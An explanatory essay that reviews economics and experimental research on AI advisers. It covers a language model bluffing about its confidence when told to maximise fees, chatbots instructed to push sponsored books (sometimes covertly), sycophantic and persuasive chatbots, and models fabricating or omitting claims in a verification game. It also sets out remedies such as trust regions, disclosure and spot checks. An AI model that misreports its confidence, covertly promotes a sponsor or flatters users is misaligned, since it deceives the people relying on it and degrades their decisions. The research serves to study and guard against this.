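The agent can also protect its reputation by reporting low confidence, because the user then does the task and never sees the agent fail. In equilibrium, a strategic agent sometimes understates its confidence on easy tasks only if the user thinks fewer than half of agents are honest. If honest agents were more common, a report of high confidence would still be a better sign of an easy task than a report of low confidence.

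### What one model reported

Arghal and colleagues used the language model gpt-oss-120b as the agent and gave it the true chance of success on each task. They tested 100 combinations of δ and the user's beliefs about the agent. The model reported high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it would probably fail and 98 per cent of those it would probably complete.

The model bluffed less than the theory predicts. In the 16 combinations where the user initially trusted the agent and δ was 0.65, the only equilibrium is to bluff on every hard task, but the model did so 72 per cent of the time. The payoffs it wrote down before each choice suggest that it undervalued bluffing. On average, it put the chance that the user would delegate after a high report at 68 per cent in cases where delegation was certain. It also underestimated how well its reputation would survive a failure. Its choices were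 otherwise coherent, because when its own figures gave one report a higher payoff, it sent that report 95 per cent of the time.

These measurements show how the model behaved when told to be strategic. The instructions told it to maximise its fees and said that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The measurements do not show how often it would bluff without such instructions. The bluffing rate also depended on the wording, ranging up to 86 per cent under other versions of the prompt that explained the game.

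A second experiment used real mathematics questions, so the model had to judge its own chances. It answered each question once in a plain setting and once as an agent in the game.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Extra confidence when correct | 0.285 | 0.139 |
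| Share correct when confidence was 0.90 or more | 87% | 74% |

Overconfidence doubled, mostly because accuracy fell, and Arghal and colleagues could not explain the fall. The last two rows give clearer evidence that the reports became less useful. It became harder to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's confidence, and more than half of its reports in the game were exactly 1.0.

### How the loss divides

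To estimate the harm from the bluffing, Arghal and colleagues took the model's measured reports and calculated how a user following a fixed rule would respond to them. A naive user delegates after every high report, while a sophisticated user knows how often the agent bluffs and delegates only when the chance of success is high enough.

A simplified, one-round version shows how the loss arises. Suppose every agent is strategic and reports high confidence on all easy tasks and 56 per cent of hard ones. The table gives the user's total gain over 100 tasks, compared with doing them all without the agent.

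| Easy tasks in 100 | Gain with honest reports | Naive user's gain | Sophisticated user's gain | Information destruction | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 60 | 15.0 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| 40 | 10.0 | −5.1 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 5.1 |
| 20 | 5.0 | −15.2 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 15.2 |

With 60 easy tasks, the agent also reports high confidence on about 22 hard ones. The chance of success after a high report is 66 per cent, so the sophisticated user delegates, as the naive user does. Both know less than they would with an honest agent, and being sophisticated doesn't recover any of the loss. With 40 easy tasks, the chance of success after a high report falls to 53 per cent, so the sophisticated user stops delegating. This user avoids exploitation but still misses the 10.0 that honest reports would have brought.

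Arghal and colleagues find that the naive user loses an average of 68 per cent of the possible gains from delegation over the full two-round game, across the combinations they tested. Information destruction accounts for 71 per cent of that loss, so even a sophisticated user would lose about 48 per cent of the possible gains. Teaching users to be wary would therefore prevent less than a third of the average loss. The share due to information destruction rises with p, the probability that the agent is honest, from 59 per cent when p is 0.1 to 95 per cent when p is 0.9.

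The figures depend on several assumptions. Arghal and colleagues measured only the first round and assumed that strategic agents bluff on every hard task in the second. The 68 per cent figure comes from the prompt that produced the least bluffing, and it rises to 85 per cent under the prompt that was worst for the user. They may also have overstated bluffing by less able agents, because they gave them the same bluffing rate as an able one. In a separate test, the model bluffed about 11 percentage points less often when told its ability was low.

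A more capable agent does less harm, even if it is no more honest. If every agent is strategic and has low ability, the naive user loses 562 per cent of the possible gains and would be far better off without the agent. The loss falls to 36 per cent if every agent is able. Once about 64 per cent of agents are able, the naive user does better with an agent than without one.

Once that share passes about 73 per cent, the naive user also does better than a suspicious user who knows how agents bluff but is too pessimistic about their ability. In an example from Arghal and colleagues, every agent is strategic and able, finds 80 per cent of its tasks easy, and bluffs on half of the hard ones in the first round. The suspicious user wrongly believes that half of agents have low ability and half are honest. Both users delegate after a high report in the first round. After a failure or a low report,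 which together happen about 30 per cent of the time, the suspicious user refuses to delegate in the second round and earns 0.50. The naive user delegates and earns 0.61 on average, even though the agent now reports high confidence on everything. Arghal and colleagues prove that knowing how agents report never hurts a user who is also right about how many are honest and how many are able.

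## Whether people take AI advice at face value

The naive user in the delegation game hands over the task after every report of high confidence. Several experiments from 2026 tested how closely real people follow that rule, and their results seem to conflict. Shoppers chose sponsored books far more often when a chatbot promoted them, and few noticed the promotion. But flattering advice about money, taxes and gifts brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, which is hard to explain if users believe every compliment.

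### A chatbot with books to sell

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The software randomly marked one in five of the displayed books as sponsored, so sponsorship carried no information about a book's quality. Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The rest used a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading language models and worked in one of four ways.

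| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, but told to hide the promotion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

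The last column shows the share of the books each participant named as promoted that really were promoted, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero. Choosing at random would produce a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time, so the search page had almost no effect. Replacing the search page with a chatbot also made little difference unless the chatbot was instructed to persuade. Even then, only 22 per cent of participants in the third condition reported any bias.

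The chatbots rarely invented facts, but they wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on the others, and they attached caveats to the others. People chose a sponsored book more often in conversations with more of these caveats, but the caveats may not have been the cause, because the models adapted their tactics to each conversation. To correct for this kind of slant, a reader would have to discount the praise and also guess what the chatbot could have said in favour of the other books.

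The warning and labels lowered the sponsored share by 5.7 points, a statistically insignificant change. Allowing for sampling error, the true reduction could be as large as about 12 points, but that is still less than a third of the chatbot's effect compared with random choice. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled condition in February and the unlabelled one in January, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

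After choosing, participants could swap their book for $1. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbot had created real conviction, since people who had only given in to it would have taken the money. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion conditions, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. It fell by 3 points with the neutral chatbot and hardly at all with the search page. People who had seen the labels changed their minds as often as those who had not. Either they had not taken in the labels, or they were reacting to learning that the experiment was about manipulation.

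The experiment provides less evidence about harm than about influence. For each request, the chatbot retrieved the five closest matches, and one of these, picked at random, became the sponsored book. The sponsored book was therefore about as suitable as the other four, so a reader with no preference among them lost little by taking the one the chatbot praised. A real sponsor might pay to promote a worse or more expensive book.

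### Flattering advice that narrows differences

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked about 1,500 Americans to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to divide savings between a bank account and a share fund, how much to give a stranger, and how much tax somebody owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For some decisions, they then talked to a chatbot for about three minutes, starting with a message that mentioned this leaning.

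The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the arguments it raised supported the user's leaning. A user who took its arguments at face value would move further in that direction, and users with opposite leanings would end up further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent expected a sycophantic chatbot to have this effect. Instead, the two groups of users moved 0.22 standard deviations closer together, closing about a fifth of the gap. The advice also reduced people's errors on questions with a correct answer.

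When instructed to be more sycophantic, the chatbot raised the share of supporting arguments to 77 per cent. Sycophancy affected people's decisions, but even at this higher level, the groups ended up only about as far apart as they were without advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann explain this with a model of a user who expects a certain amount of sycophancy. Suppose two people guess a number, one starting at 0.6 and the other at 0.4. The AI system's own estimate is 0.5, but it shifts its answer towards each user's side by a slant g. Each user removes the slant e they expect, then settles halfway between the result and their first guess.

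If g equals e, both users recover 0.5. They finish at 0.55 and 0.45, and the gap between them shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1. Any slant beyond what they expect pushes the two readings apart by 2(g − e), and half of that reaches their final guesses, so

gap after advice = 0.1 + (g − e)

| Actual slant g | Gap if users expect 0.05 | Gap if users expect none |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
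| 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

On average, sycophancy does not harm users who correctly anticipate how much of it there is. Users who lean opposite ways have to correct for it in opposite directions, which they can do because each knows which way they were leaning. If the advice is more slanted than they expect, it brings their views together less, as it did in the more sycophantic condition. The last column describes naive users, who expect no slant.

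That column also shows a weakness in the argument. With a slant of 0.05, the gap between naive users shrinks too, from 0.20 to 0.15. Advice that contains real information brings even naive users closer together, as long as the slant is less than half the distance between their first guesses. The experiment's main result is therefore compatible both with users who correct for sycophancy and with users who never think about it.

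A comparison of frequent and infrequent AI users might separate the two. The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI tools at least weekly, and by 0.10 among the rest. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that infrequent users underestimate how sycophantic chatbots are. But frequent users also rated the conversations more useful, so they may have given the advice more weight.

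The model supports the second explanation over the first. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap narrowed by 0.03 among both frequent and infrequent users. If infrequent users had underestimated the slant, they should also have ended up further apart than frequent users with this chatbot, because the two columns of the table differ by 0.05 in every row. A difference in weight would produce the observed pattern, because the weight people give advice doesn't affect the gap when the advice neither narrows nor widens it. The estimates are too imprecise to settle the question, but the evidence that experience teaches people to correct for flattery is weaker than it looks.

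Users who do correct for sycophancy rely on it staying at the level they are used to. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found that none was as sycophantic as the more sycophantic chatbot in their study, and that sycophancy had not trended upward since 2024. Participants also found that chatbot slightly less useful, which gives developers little reason to make their models more sycophantic.

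### Examples that fit the user's guess

Sycophantic advice does more damage when it contains nothing new. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated their best guess and their confidence in it, and between rounds a chatbot gave them another example.

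Many people guess that the rule is "even numbers going up by two". If the chatbot then offers 8-10-12, the example fits both their guess and the true rule. Suppose a user thinks the two rules are equally likely, and that one in ten sets of even numbers goes up by two. A user who thinks 8-10-12 was chosen at random will consider it ten times as likely under the narrow rule as under the true one. Their confidence in the narrow rule rises from 50 to 91 per cent, and a second example raises it to 99 per cent. A user who knew that the chatbot was choosing examples to match the guess would stay at 50 per cent.

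The naive user in this calculation has no desire to be proved right and applies Bayes' rule correctly. The user's only mistake is to treat the chatbot's examples as a fair sample, as some readers did with the 11 firms in *Good to Great*.

| Examples from the chatbot | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −57 points |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −21 points |
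| Chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +10 points |
| Ordinary chatbot, no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5 points |

An ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as one told to confirm whatever the user believed. Every participant received examples of some kind, so the experiment does not show whether the ordinary chatbot was worse than no help. Its users would have had little chance of finding the rule from 2-4-6 alone.

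People may check advice more carefully when they can see its slant. *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* describes trials in which 2,500 people evaluated information with help from AI assistants of various political leanings. They performed better with a partisan assistant than with a neutral one, especially when its leaning opposed their own. Yet they underrated the partisan assistants' help and overrated the neutral ones'. When people had two assistants, one on either side of their own position, they judged the help accurately.

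### Being persuaded and being naive

AI systems can be very persuasive when told to be. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people argue for policy positions in written conversations. The AI systems moved opinions by about 14 percentage points more than a chat about a non-political topic did. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved them by about 8 points, despite cash bonuses and paid time to prepare.

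The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the experimenters limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

A shift of 14 points does not by itself show that these people were naive. Somebody who hears 37 relevant facts for the first time may have good reason to change their mind. But a sophisticated listener would also allow for the facts the speaker left out and for the chance that some of the claims were false. Hackenburg and colleagues have more direct evidence of credulity about false claims. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and people who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

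A chatbot can persuade people even when they know it is trying to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally, and they did so for eight weeks. Other voters used an unmodified chatbot throughout, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot argued openly against their view.

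The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, even though participants were far more likely than people who had chatted about autumn to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. The eight weeks of covert argument moved support by 1 point, which is within sampling error. On a finer scale built from three questions, the effects were 0.36 standard deviations for the open conversation and 0.034 for the covert argument.

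The small covert effect does not prove that users saw through the chatbot. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and never mentioned it to 40 per cent of the people it was supposed to persuade. Velez and colleagues estimate that even among those who did hear an argument, the effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations. But a covert argument was typically a passing remark of about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation, so even a credulous user had little to believe. The remarks did make people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

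Warnings can weaken persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that tried to change their view on a political question. The researchers first warned some of them that language models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning roughly halved the change in their views. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take had no detectable further effect, perhaps because they could work that out from its first message.

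Discounting AI advice can leave people with less accurate beliefs. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied conversations in which ChatGPT corrected people's mistaken beliefs. Short messages implying that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced the correction by 28 per cent. People who saw these messages were more often wrong, like the level-2 receiver who meets an honest sender. Orchinik and Rand's participants discussed questions on which both sides have reasonable arguments, so their halved response could reflect sensible discounting or a general reluctance to listen.

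The sponsorship labels provide the clearest test of naivety, because they changed only what readers knew about the chatbot's interests, not the tactics it used. Readers barely responded to the labels, which suggests credulity. But some may have thought that publishers pay to promote their better books, which would have made choosing a sponsored one reasonable.

### Why the results differ

Warnings halved the effect of political arguments, but a warning and labels did little for book buyers. The political warning explained how a chatbot might mislead, whereas a label only marks a product. Suspicion is also of little use to a receiver who has no information of their own. A voter who distrusts the chatbot can keep their existing opinion, but a reader facing five unfamiliar books must still pick one, with the chatbot's descriptions as the main guide.

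This also helps explain why covert promotion worked for books but not for basic income. Every reader had asked the chatbot for help with a choice they were about to make, while most of the voters were asking about something else and already had a view on the policy.

Using chatbots often doesn't give people experience with every bias a chatbot can have. Someone who uses one every week has been flattered many times, but may never have used one instructed to sell a certain book. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that voters who discussed a policy with a model steered towards a political position moved 3.5 percentage points towards that position, and that familiarity with language models made no difference. The experiment detected no persuasion when the same models were not steered.

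A chatbot's instructions also seem to matter more than the stakes. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. People who first discussed it with a chatbot pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who talked to another participant and £30.40 for those who talked to nobody. The differences were not statistically significant. In one of Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, a chatbot instructed to raise money for Save the Children increased donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence, more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

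The difference in stakes may not explain why people listened to a chatbot about £1 but thought for themselves about £97. The £97 was a lottery prize that most participants could not expect to win, so the stakes differed by less than the two amounts. The first chatbot was also a fundraiser, while the second was an adviser that mostly went along with the user, which gives even a naive user little reason to change their mind. When the adviser suggested an amount, the average was about £37, nearly the same as human advisers suggested, although the same model gave away the full £97 every time the experimenters asked it to make the decision itself.

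Participants in the lottery study rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy than the human advisers, yet their donations were no different. High trust ratings are therefore poor evidence that people will do what a chatbot recommends. However, the result is imprecise enough that talking to the chatbot could have reduced the average pledge by as much as £10 compared with no advice.

The Save the Children experiment, in which people gave away real money, counts against another possible explanation, that opinions are easier to move than choices because changing an opinion has no consequences. How soon people have to act may matter more. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign that persuades a voter in spring may lose most of that effect by autumn, but a shop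 only needs its customer to stay persuaded until they pay.

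## Rules and institutions that protect the receiver

Someone who asks a chatbot for advice usually cannot find out whether it has instructions to sell them something. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) ask how a receiver in that position should use the advice. In their model, the adviser reports truthfully with probability p, the alignment probability, which the receiver knows. Otherwise the adviser may say anything, and the receiver prepares for the worst case, in which the adviser tries to do as much harm as possible.

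### A limit on trust

Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, and the adviser knows which. The receiver chooses a number between 0 and 1 and loses the squared distance from 1 if the statement is true, or from 0 if it is false. Without advice, the receiver's best choice is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.25.

A harmful adviser tells this receiver the opposite of the truth. Someone who believes every report then loses nothing if the adviser is honest and 1 if not, which averages 1 − p. Suppose instead that the receiver acts at a after hearing "certainly true" and at 1 − a after hearing "certainly false". The expected loss is

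p · (1 − a)² + (1 − p) · a²

This is smallest at a = p, where it equals p · (1 − p). With p = 0.8, the receiver should read a report of certainty as 80 per cent.

| Alignment probability p | Loss when reading certainty as p | Loss when believing every report | Loss when ignoring the adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

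At p = 0.7, a receiver who believes the adviser already does worse than one who ignores the advice, but a receiver who discounts the advice still gains from hearing it.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best rule is always equivalent to a trust region, a set of reported beliefs that the receiver accepts as stated. The receiver treats any report outside the region as if it lay on the edge, and then combines it with their own information in the usual way. In the example, the region runs from 20 to 80 per cent, but a fully informed adviser never reports anything inside it. More reports fall inside the region when honest advisers are often unsure. If an honest adviser's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, and p is still 0.8, the region runs from about 33 to 67 per cent. The receiver then accepts a report of 60 per cent but treats a report of 95 per cent as 67 per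 cent.

Moderate reports are safe to believe because a harmful adviser does more damage with an extreme report. The receiver learns moderate estimates exactly but cannot tell extreme ones apart, whereas in the Crawford–Sobel equilibrium a sender with a constant bias is vague in every state.

Dworczak and Smolin illustrate the rule with an AI system that estimates the probability of cancer from a scan. A hospital would use mid-range estimates as reported and cap the nearly certain ones. It would need other support, such as a follow-up test or a second doctor's opinion, to act on anything close to certainty.

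Capping doesn't help when the receiver has only two possible actions and no information of their own, because the best rule is then almost always to trust every report or none. Dworczak and Smolin's threshold for p is the larger of the receiver's possible gain and possible loss from acting, divided by their sum. For the doctors in Fudenberg and Liang's example, who stood to gain 0.4 or lose 0.6 per patient, the threshold is again 0.6.

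When there are only two states, an adviser is worth consulting only if p, the probability that the adviser is honest, is above one half. Otherwise, the receiver can't rely on doing the opposite of what they hear, because a harmful adviser can tell the truth just often enough to make the reports worthless. With p = 0.4, for example, a harmful adviser who tells the truth one time in six makes the reports right exactly half the time.

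With more states the threshold can be much lower. Suppose one of ten boxes contains a prize and the adviser is honest one time in five. A receiver who opens the box the adviser names wins at least 20 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for a guess. To make the advice worthless, a harmful adviser would have to name each box equally often wherever the prize was, which is impossible because the honest reports already name the prize box 20 per cent of the time. Dworczak and Smolin prove that with N states the threshold lies between 1/N and one half, depending on what the adviser knows, provided the receiver's decision is fine-grained enough to respond to any information.

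The main objection to the rule is that hardly anyone knows p for a real adviser, let alone for an AI system. In the true-or-false example, an error in the receiver's estimate of p adds the square of that error to the loss. If p is really 0.6 and the receiver thinks it is 0.9, the loss is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33, and ignoring the adviser would have been better. When p is 0.6, the advice helps only if the receiver's estimate falls between 0.5 and 0.7. The adviser's record may be a poor guide to p, because an adviser who plans to lie later has reason to be truthful now.

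One could also object that most biased advisers are sellers, not enemies. If p is still 0.8 but a dishonest adviser always says "certainly true", the cautious rule and believing everything both lose 0.10 on average, so caution doesn't increase the loss. But a receiver who knew which way the adviser leaned could reduce the average loss to 0.083 by believing "certainly false" completely and discounting only "certainly true".

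### Disclosing the conflict

Disclosure rules are meant to inform receivers of the sender's bias, b. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly all policies on conflicts of interest, though otherwise different, rely on disclosure. In theory, disclosure should work well for sophisticated receivers, who can subtract the right amount from the sender's message once they know b.

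Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosing a conflict of interest can leave receivers worse off. People generally did not discount biased advice enough, even when they knew about the conflict. Advisers, meanwhile, could become more biased after disclosing it. Cain and colleagues argue that advisers exaggerate more to offset the discounting they expect, and that they feel the warning has given them moral permission to do so.

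The first reason is that disclosure moves the adviser one step up Crawford's ladder of reasoning. The adviser now expects the client to discount the report, and so exaggerates more. If the true value is x = 0.4 and the adviser's bias is b = 0.1, disclosure raises the report from 0.5 to 0.6. Without disclosure, a naive client would have acted at 0.5. If disclosure leads the client to subtract only 0.05, the client acts at 0.55, which is further from the true value despite the added scepticism.

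Moral permission works like a fall in the cost of lying, k. With b = 0.1 and α = 0.5, halving k from 1 to 0.5 raises the inflation, b/(α + k), from 0.067 to 0.1, and more than doubles a naive receiver's loss, from 0.0044 to 0.01. Clients who ignored the disclosure would therefore be worse off than if the adviser had not disclosed the conflict.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers tested both mechanisms again and found that disclosure can still backfire. Other laboratories have had mixed results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that some experiments find harm from disclosure, while others suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce that harm. They doubt that the favourable results carry over to practice, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically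 clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain helped run the original studies, so this is one side's view of the dispute. But the argument is plausible for medicine, where a surgeon who earns more by operating may sincerely believe that the operation is best, so a patient who looks for signs of a lie will not find any.

Reputation does not necessarily protect the receiver. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy report an experiment in which agents told clients about the value of jars of coins. The agents wanted one particular jar to seem valuable, but they also had a reputation to protect. Deck and Tracy conclude that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse and may be unnecessary when agents compete for clients.

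A typical disclosure also leaves out the size of the bias. A client who hears "I receive a commission on this fund" learns the direction of the bias but has to guess how much to discount the advice. The "Sponsored" labels that barely affected book buyers also indicated only the direction.

### Teaching people what a message is worth

Knapp and Stelzeneder (2026), in *The impact of misinformation on consumer choices*, gave receivers the missing number. Half of their 200 envelopes contained $5 and half were empty. Senders with an empty envelope could label it honestly or claim that it contained $5, and they earned $3 if the receiver opened it. Among these senders, 57 per cent lied. A full envelope always carried the true label, so an envelope labelled "$5" really contained the money with probability

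1/(1 + 0.57) = 64 per cent

Receivers named the lowest price at which they would sell an unopened envelope that had a 64 per cent chance of containing $5. Later they priced a lottery ticket with the same chance of paying $5, and Knapp and Stelzeneder counted the difference between the two prices as the receiver's error. One group of receivers learned the share of liars before pricing the envelope. A second group had an on-screen slider that converted any guess about that share into the chance that the envelope held $5, and a third group had both.

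Receivers with no help were off by 77 cents on average. The error was 18 cents smaller for those who knew the share of liars, 12 cents smaller for those with the slider and 16 cents smaller for those with both, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Knapp and Stelzeneder calculated that the experiment had at most a 37 per cent chance of detecting effects of this size, so it was too small to settle whether the help works.

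The receivers may also have had little credulity for the help to reduce. Someone who believed the label would have priced the envelope as a certain $5. The average price was $3.16, almost the same as the $3.13 for the lottery ticket, because some receivers priced the envelope too high, others priced it too low, and the errors nearly cancelled out. The help reduced errors among men, people with more education and those with full marks on a short reasoning test. But Knapp and Stelzeneder had not planned these comparisons, and the people with full marks had larger errors than the others to begin with.

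Education looks more useful where people start out too trusting. Knapp and Stelzeneder cite an experiment by Akesson and colleagues (2023) in which fake online reviews led shoppers to choose worse products, costing them about 12 cents for every dollar they spent. A lesson about fake reviews cut that loss by nearly half. The reviews in the experiment did not change in response to the lesson, but a real sender may exaggerate more to the people the lesson did not reach.

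### An opponent who has the evidence

Another way to protect naive receivers is to let someone with the opposite interest speak to them. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) shows when this succeeds, assuming verifiable disclosure.

Suppose a product's quality is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a naive buyer takes silence to mean 0.5. The seller stays silent, but a rival who also knows the quality and wants the buyer's estimate to be as low as possible gains by proving that it is 0.2. If the quality were 0.8, the seller would prove it. The buyer always ends up with the right estimate without thinking about anyone's motives.

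The receiver is protected if, for every mistake they might make, at least one informed party prefers the decision that the full facts would support and can prove those facts. That party will then speak up and correct the mistake.

Disagreement between the senders is not enough to meet this condition. Suppose one seller wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high and another wants it to be 0.3 too high. Both prefer an estimate that is 0.15 too high to the truth, so neither will correct it. Similarly, adding an analyst from another investment bank would have done little for Merrill Lynch's small clients if that bank also wanted fees from Internet companies. A short seller, who profits when a share price falls, would have gladly shown them Blodget's e-mail about GoTo. But no short seller had it, so the second part of the condition was not met.

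Opposed senders help much less when they cannot prove anything. If one always says 0.9 and the other always says 0.1, whatever the truth is, a receiver who averages the two messages always gets 0.5. Having two senders did not stop the exaggeration in Minozzi and Woon's experiment, and competing interpretations did not help Schwartzstein and Sunderam's jury.

A sophisticated audience can still learn from two opposing parties that fabricate reports. Dworczak and Smolin describe a model by Alonso and Padró i Miquel (2025) in which two parties may replace honest reports with their own, one to push public opinion up and the other to push it down. Citizens who understand this take moderate reports, those within an interval, at face value and treat more extreme ones as if they lay at its ends. This is the same pattern as the trust region, although nobody in the model aims to harm the citizens.

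### A second opinion that the adviser expects

Many people now get a second opinion from an AI assistant. The assistant may have no stake in the outcome, but the first adviser can easily predict its answer by asking the same system the same question. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, study an adviser who does this and adjusts the advice in response. The client does not suspect this and takes a weighted average of the recommendations.

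Suppose the adviser wants the client to settle on 100, the client's assistant would recommend 80, and the client has no prior opinion and trusts both equally. If the client is certain to ask the assistant, the adviser recommends 120 so that the average is 100. If the client is certain not to ask, the adviser recommends 100. When the adviser does not know whether the client will ask, he or she must choose one recommendation for both cases.

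| Chance that the client asks the assistant | Adviser recommends | Client's decision without the assistant | Client's decision with the assistant | Adviser's expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | – | 0 |
| 50% | 104 | 104 | 92 | 40 |
| 67% | 107 | 107 | 93 | 44 |
| 90% | 114 | 114 | 97 | 28 |
| 100% | 120 | – | 100 | 0 |

If 100 is the right answer, the adjustment improves the client's decision on average, although a client who never asks the assistant gets worse advice because other clients do. If the right answer is instead 80, as the assistant says, and the adviser earns more when the client chooses 100, a client who always checks with the assistant still chooses 100. Checking unpredictably helps only slightly. When the adviser puts the chance of a check at 67 per cent, the client's expected squared error is 356, compared with 400 when the adviser is certain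 that the client will check or certain that the client won't. A second opinion protects this client only if the adviser does not expect it or the client asks why the two recommendations are so far apart.

Liu and Sinchaisri also ran a forecasting experiment with 69 people. Participants received advice from an "enterprise AI", which played the adviser, and a "personal AI". The researchers had fixed both sets of numbers in advance. Participants gave 37 per cent of the weight to the enterprise AI, 28 per cent to the personal AI and 35 per cent to their own first guess. In some rounds, the enterprise AI's number was wrong by as much as the personal AI's but in the opposite direction, so a simple average of the two would have been exactly right. Participants' forecasts were off by 24.9 in these rounds, compared with 30.3 when the enterprise AI's number did not offset the personal AI's error. The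 estimate of this difference is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

Small obstacles often stopped people from getting the second opinion. When participants had ten seconds to type a four-character code to see the personal AI's advice, they obtained it half the time. With a ten-character code, this fell to 30 per cent. Over ten rounds that required a code, 20 of the 69 participants never saw the advice.

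### Checking some of the claims

A receiver can deter lying by checking only some of the sender's claims. Suppose a false claim is worth 1 to the sender if it goes undetected, and the receiver checks one claim in four at random. The sender's expected gain from lying is then 0.75 minus a quarter of the penalty for being caught, so any penalty above 3 deters it. This works only for claims that somebody can check.

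Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, used a tournament to test how language models handle a mix of checkable and uncheckable claims. One model played a job applicant, a patient making an insurance claim or the seller of a used car. It was given 12 or 24 facts about the case, half of them checkable, and received a small penalty for each one it mentioned. Another model read the message, checked a few of the claims, also with a penalty for checking, and estimated all the facts. The sender's goal was for some estimates to be accurate and others to be too high, and it received a heavy penalty if a check exposed a lie.

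Five models played both roles, and Mahmud and colleagues conclude that skill as a sender and skill as a receiver are largely opposites. Kimi K2 Thinking was one of the two best senders but a poor receiver, while Gemini 3 Flash was the best receiver but a weak sender. The pattern is clear among four of the models, but GPT-4.1 mini came last in both roles, and when it is included, the two sets of ratings are almost unrelated. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but a company should not assume that a model that writes persuasive claims will also judge them well.

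The researchers then changed the rules for one pair of models. When nothing was checkable and claims were free, the sender invented and exaggerated far more. When the receiver automatically saw the truth about every fact the sender mentioned, the sender invented almost nothing but left out more of the unfavourable facts. The receiver's estimates were most accurate with full checking and least accurate with none. Verification therefore helped, but the receiver still has to ask what the sender left out.

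The models seem to have done this poorly. In the games with 24 facts, at least three of the five models estimated the values of omitted facts to be close to their usual average, as a naive receiver does when the sender is silent. This may not be a mistake, because mentioning a fact had a cost and some omissions weren't meant to mislead.

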